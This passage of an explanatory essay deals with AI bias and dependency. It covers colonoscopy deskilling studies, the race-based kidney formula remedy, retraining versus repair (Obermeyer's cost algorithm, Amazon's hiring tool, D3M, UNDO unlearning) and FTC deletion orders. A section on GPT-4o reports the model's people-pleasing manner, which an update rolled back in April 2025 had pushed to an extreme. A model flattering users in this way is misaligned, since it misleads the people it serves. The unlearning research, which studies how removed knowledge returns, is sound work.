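The study did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors in busier clinics might have spent less time on each patient whether or not they used AI. In a later reply to critics, three of the study's researchers described the work as a way of generating hypotheses.

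A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
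|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. But the two studies used different AI products and counted different growths, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The risk is not well established, but it is plausible enough to test for.

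### Attachment to GPT-4o

Users can also come to depend on a model's manner. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after protests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

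OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage may understate users' attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Shortly before the withdrawal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate the model themselves.

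The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the manner people had grown attached to as people-pleasing. The update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 had taken the same tendency to an extreme. Making a model less agreeable may therefore remove what some users like best about it, and they may look for a substitute that still has the fault. The protests do not show how many users felt this way, and some protesters objected for practical reasons unrelated to flattery.

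### Kidney patients' lost waiting time

Past decisions remain in force after a repair unless someone changes them. The clearest example is a medical formula rather than a learned model. Doctors use it to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, based on a blood test and facts such as age and sex. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that a widely used 1999 version raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, on the unfounded assumption that they had more muscle. Later versions raised it by 16% or 8%.

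In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. With the 21% increase, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 21.8 and did not qualify until the unadjusted figure fell to about 16.5. Waiting time is one of the most important factors in who gets a kidney, so patients who started late ranked lower in the queue for years.

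Correcting the formula was simpler than repairing a neural network. A task force recommended an equation without race in 2021, and the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, required it from July 2022. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that the new requirement did not apply to Black patients already on the waiting list, so their start dates still reflected the old formula.

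OPTN therefore adopted a separate remedy, described in its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. From January 2023, hospitals had to review their lists and backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the formula had delayed. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a median of 1.7 years of extra time, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026).

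HealthDay was reporting a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, who examined the records of 181,314 transplant candidates. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then declined slowly, at the same pace as the rate for other candidates. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began, although giving one patient extra priority could have made another wait longer. The study compared rates over time and was not a randomised trial, so another change in early 2023 could have contributed to the rise, but only if it affected Black candidates and not the others.

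The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the patients with extra time received a kidney during the study, though many of them would presumably have received one eventually. Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any extra time. Some of the others may not have learned that they had kidney disease until their kidneys failed, and Khazanchi suggests that some hospitals lacked the resources to search old records.

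Obayemi and colleagues found that missing records were the main obstacle at one large transplant centre in Illinois. Of 274 Black patients the centre reviewed, 109 were credited with extra waiting time. For 104 others, staff could not find an old blood test to prove the delay. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and 9 had died. The remedy also could not help people whom the formula had kept from joining the list.

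Repairing a biased CV screener changes its future decisions but doesn't reopen earlier ones. To find the applicants the screener wrongly rejected, the employer needs their CVs, their scores and a record of which model version produced each score.

### Ways to reduce dependency

**Version pinning** means using one fixed version of a model until everything that depends on it is ready for the next. It would have given the two teams in the screening example time to coordinate, but it postpones the work of adapting without reducing it. It also keeps the bias in use, and Facchini's audits suggest that even a fixed version can change its behaviour. Providers eventually retire old versions too. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* (Patel, 2026), a customer of Microsoft's cloud service asks whether a model is about to be retired, because live software depends on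 it.

**Staged replacement** moves users to the new model gradually or lets them keep the old one for a limited time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to some older models for organisations. OpenAI reversed its abrupt withdrawal of GPT-4o within a day, but it gave notice of a second withdrawal six months later, and that one went ahead. This is weak evidence for giving notice, because OpenAI had released newer models in the meantime and said they addressed most of the complaints.

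**Parallel running** sends the same cases to the old and repaired models while only one of them affects decisions. If the employer also ran the shortlisting program on both sets of scores, it would see women's selection rate rise from 30.9% to 50.0% before any applicant was affected. It could also calculate Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score from the same comparison. Parallel running can reveal problems only in the programs the employer knows about, and it cannot show how recruiters will react to recommendations they have not seen. Support for parallel running comes more from this reasoning than from trials, while training for compatibility has at least some experimental support.

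**Practice without the system** is a common proposal for preserving skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a response to the Polish study, recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. The audits would reveal a decline, but the benefit of the practice is unproven. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they were doing almost half their colonoscopies without AI. Practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

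There is better evidence for using warnings to prevent inherited errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used a task much like their earlier one and found that people copied fewer of the AI's errors when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But a warning alone is not enough, because people who had been warned still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

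**Correcting stored decisions** has the strongest evidence from actual use, which comes from the kidney policy. An employer could rerun past applications through the repaired screener and invite wrongly rejected people to reapply, although it could not give them a job that someone else now holds. It should also correct or exclude the old decisions before using them as training data. Correcting past decisions requires keeping records for long enough, which can conflict with privacy rules such as the AI Act's duty to delete sensitive data after correcting a bias. An employer that deletes its data on race as soon as it repairs the model may be unable to tell whom the old model harmed.

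## Whether retraining from scratch would cure the bias

An operator whose repairs keep failing may decide that it has to start again with a new model. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training spreads a bias through a model's weights.
2. A partial repair leaves traces from which the bias can return.
3. A new model starts from random weights, which contain no such traces.
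4. Therefore, only full retraining removes the bias.

There is good evidence that bias spreads through the weights. Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender after other researchers had removed the main gender direction. Qiao, Ding and colleagues found that about half the examples in one dataset widened a gap in selection rates. But a bias that a model stores in many places may still affect its decisions through a small part of its activations. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated racial gaps in models' hiring decisions by shifting activations along one direction at each layer.

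Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide unusually clear evidence that a repaired model keeps traces of what was removed. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another, which they call the oracle, on the English text only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. They also trained a third model to copy the oracle, starting from random weights. When they briefly trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, while the third model learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Since the three models had behaved alike before the Korean training, the difference must have been in the weights.

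These traces had an effect only because someone trained the model on Korean again. An operator that never trains its model further faces less risk from them, though rewording a prompt or compressing the model can also bring back what a repair has hidden.

A model retrained from scratch starts with random weights, which contain none of the bias the old model learned. But if the developer uses the same data and the same target, training can put the same bias into the new weights, so retraining does not necessarily cure it.

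### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

US hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

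The algorithm did not use race. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care that come with poverty, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

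Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly cost, and that a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less. A perfect prediction of cost gives the same score to a white patient with 4 conditions and a Black patient with 4.9, because both cost $8,000. The real algorithm came close to this. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so anyone who checked only its cost predictions would have found little bias.

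Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in its top 3%.

| Training target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
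| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The new cost model is the closest test here of retraining on the old target, and the retraining did not help. Black patients made up an even smaller share of the new model's top group than of the original algorithm's (17.7%), although the researchers tested the new model on only a third of the data. Changing the new model's target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in its top group.

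The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained a model with the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed the target to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The improvement came from the new target rather than from retraining itself.

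The old model could have stayed in use. In one simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues kept its scores and the number of patients enrolled at each score, and used the new health model only to choose among patients with similar scores. Black patients made up 26.9% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% when they chose at random among patients with similar scores and 29.2% when they used the health model alone. Adding the health model to the biased one therefore achieved about four-fifths of the gain from using the health model alone.

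The new target may have a weaker version of the same fault. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of recorded conditions could still understate their needs.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon could not switch to a better target so easily. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that the company began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

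Amazon made the models neutral to those terms, but people familiar with the project said the models might still find other ways to discriminate. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". New models trained on the same CVs would probably have learned much the same patterns, because the patterns were in the data.

The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the bias and because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The account relies on five anonymous sources and gives no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the health-care study, but it shows a company withdrawing a system after a narrow repair failed to remove the cause of the bias.

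### Removing harmful training examples

Retraining works better when the developer can find the source of a bias and remove it first. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues at MIT (2024), describes a method that estimates how each training example affects the model's predictions, removes the examples that do the most harm to badly served groups, and trains a new model on the rest.

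For a test example $z$, let $\tau(z)_i$ be the estimated effect of training example $i$ on the model's confidence in the correct answer. The researchers average these effects within each group $g$ to get $\tau(g)_i$. They then combine the groups, giving more weight to those on which the current model has a higher loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

If $A_i$ is negative, they remove example $i$. Suppose a classifier that judges whether people are young or old has a loss of 0.2 on young women and 1.2 on old women. The weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. A photograph that raises the model's confidence by 0.02 for young women but lowers it by 0.01 for old women has a score of

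$$0.27\times0.02-0.73\times0.01\approx-0.002,$$

so the method removes it, even though its benefit to one group is larger than its harm to the other.

The table gives the accuracy for the worst-served group on four tasks. The middle column is Kirichenko and colleagues' method.

| Task | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Harmful examples removed, whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old | 56.7% | 70.4% | 75.6% |
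| Blond hair or not | 45.9% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Waterbird or landbird | 57.9% | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| How one sentence relates to another | 67.2% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

Full retraining clearly beat last-layer retraining only on the age task. On the other tasks the two methods were within 2 points of each other, with last-layer retraining slightly better on birds. Jain and colleagues attribute the birds result to the last-layer retraining set, which had 133 examples from the worst-served group, compared with 56 in the training data.

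On the age task, the method removed about 10,000 of the 50,000 training photographs. That is still a fifth of the data, but making the groups equal in size would have meant removing 30,000. Many of the most harmful photographs had wrong labels, which a developer could correct instead of discarding the photographs.

The method needs group labels only for a small validation set. Another version needs no group labels and instead groups test examples whose predictions depend on unusual parts of the training data. It reached 75 to 84% on the same four tasks. The researchers told Zewe (*Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*) that finding unknown biases this way would still require some intuition about which groups to look for.

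Jain and colleagues estimated the effects by training 100 models, each on half the data. This is reasonable for small classifiers but far too expensive for a large language model. Cheaper estimates exist, but a common stereotype may not come from a small set of harmful examples, which is also an obstacle for unlearning.

### Training a student on a repaired model

A developer can also repair the old model and then train a new one on its outputs. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's probabilities for each next word. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so it should not inherit traces that don't affect the outputs.

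Lee and colleagues used three unlearning methods to make a teacher model unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, and then trained a student model from random weights to copy it. The students generally relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it. Students resisted relearning less when their teachers had unlearned the skill poorly.

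Training a student from random weights is still full retraining in the technical sense, and it is expensive. A cheaper version called UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the repaired model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a little noise. The student then learns from the repaired model until it has recovered most of its useful abilities. A higher $\alpha$ slows relearning but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have required labels for all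 of it.

UNDO did less well on a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma-2-2B. It made relearning slower, but the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the student had too little training, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining.

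The distillation tests covered skills and knowledge, not social bias, which may be harder to keep out of the student model. The student copies the teacher's behavior, including any bias that the repair missed. Cho, Kim and colleagues found that even text that never mentions a group can carry a stereotype. A teacher's full probabilities contain more information than its text. Distillation therefore seems most promising for making a thorough repair last.

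### Orders to delete models

A regulator can force a company to start again by ordering it to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came even partly from data the firm had illegally collected from Facebook users (Mintz, 2024). In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, which ran a photo app, ninety days to delete models developed with illegally collected user data. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from such data, whether or not the resulting models were biased.

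The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned bias. In December 2023, the agency alleged that the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or addressed the greater risk of misidentifying some customers because of their race or gender.

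Rite Aid agreed to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies holding them to do the same. But it had obtained the recognition technology from two vendors. If the vendors had trained it on other images, the deletion clause would not cover it, and other shops could keep using it. The rest of the settlement did more to address bias. It banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and required safeguards for any similar system. The company must stop using such a system if it cannot control the risks.

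In a 2025 review for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski discusses two criticisms of deletion. The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that orders like the one against Rite Aid resemble product recalls, which deal with harm from a product's use and can begin with a warning or a minor repair. Daniel Wilf-Townsend objects that deleting a whole model over a little unlawful data can be disproportionate, and suggests considering alternatives such as fine-tuning, unlearning and filtering. Both criticisms apply to bias. Deletion takes the old model out of use but doesn't stop the company from training a new one on similar records.

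The FTC has since become less likely to order deletion. In 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes this as a sign of a new approach to enforcement. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March 2026 that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Meador added that all options remained open, but a settlement with the dating company OkCupid, announced the same day, required no deletion.

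US firms may even take a legal risk by correcting biased outputs. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a proposed policy statement in which the FTC warns that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act lets authorities order an AI system withdrawn or recalled.

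### Choosing what to do

The best choice depends on where the bias comes from and what the operator can change. In this table, replacement means switching to another existing model, and withdrawal means no longer using AI for the task.

| Option | Known bad data source | Bias in society's records | Model reached only through a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Can remove the bias if the source goes first | Helps if the target or labels also change | Only the provider can do it |
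| Partial repair | Cheaper and sometimes almost as effective | Can correct decisions, but the records stay biased | Limited to prompts, filters and adjusted outputs |
| Replacement | Works if the new model did not learn from that source | The new model may have learned from similar records | Possible, but requires a new audit |
| Withdrawal | Useful until a repair is ready | Sensible if there is no acceptable target | Possible if people can still do the work |

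The case for retraining is strongest when the bias has a known source, such as a batch of mislabelled photographs, especially if the model is a small classifier that takes hours to train. For a large language model, the operator could first try a partial repair and test whether it lasts. If the bias entered during fine-tuning, the operator may only need to go back to the model from before that stage and fine-tune it again with corrected data.

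When the bias is in society's records, the operator should check what the model is trained to predict before paying for any training. The health-care manufacturer could measure illness more directly than by cost. An employer may have nothing better than its own past hiring decisions or its managers' ratings, both of which may be biased. In that case, it could choose a fairness standard and adjust the cutoffs, where the law allows, or have people rank candidates instead of the model. People can be biased too, so replacing the model is an improvement only if their decisions are fairer.

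A firm that reaches a model only through a provider can start by filtering names and other irrelevant details from its inputs, then test the results on its own task. If a serious gap remains, it could test other providers' models. The same provider's next version is less promising, since Facchini found that successor models still favoured founders from elite universities. If no alternative passes, the firm can stop using AI for the decisions in which the bias does most harm and keep it for work such as removing duplicate applications, roughly as Amazon did with what remained of its hiring tool.
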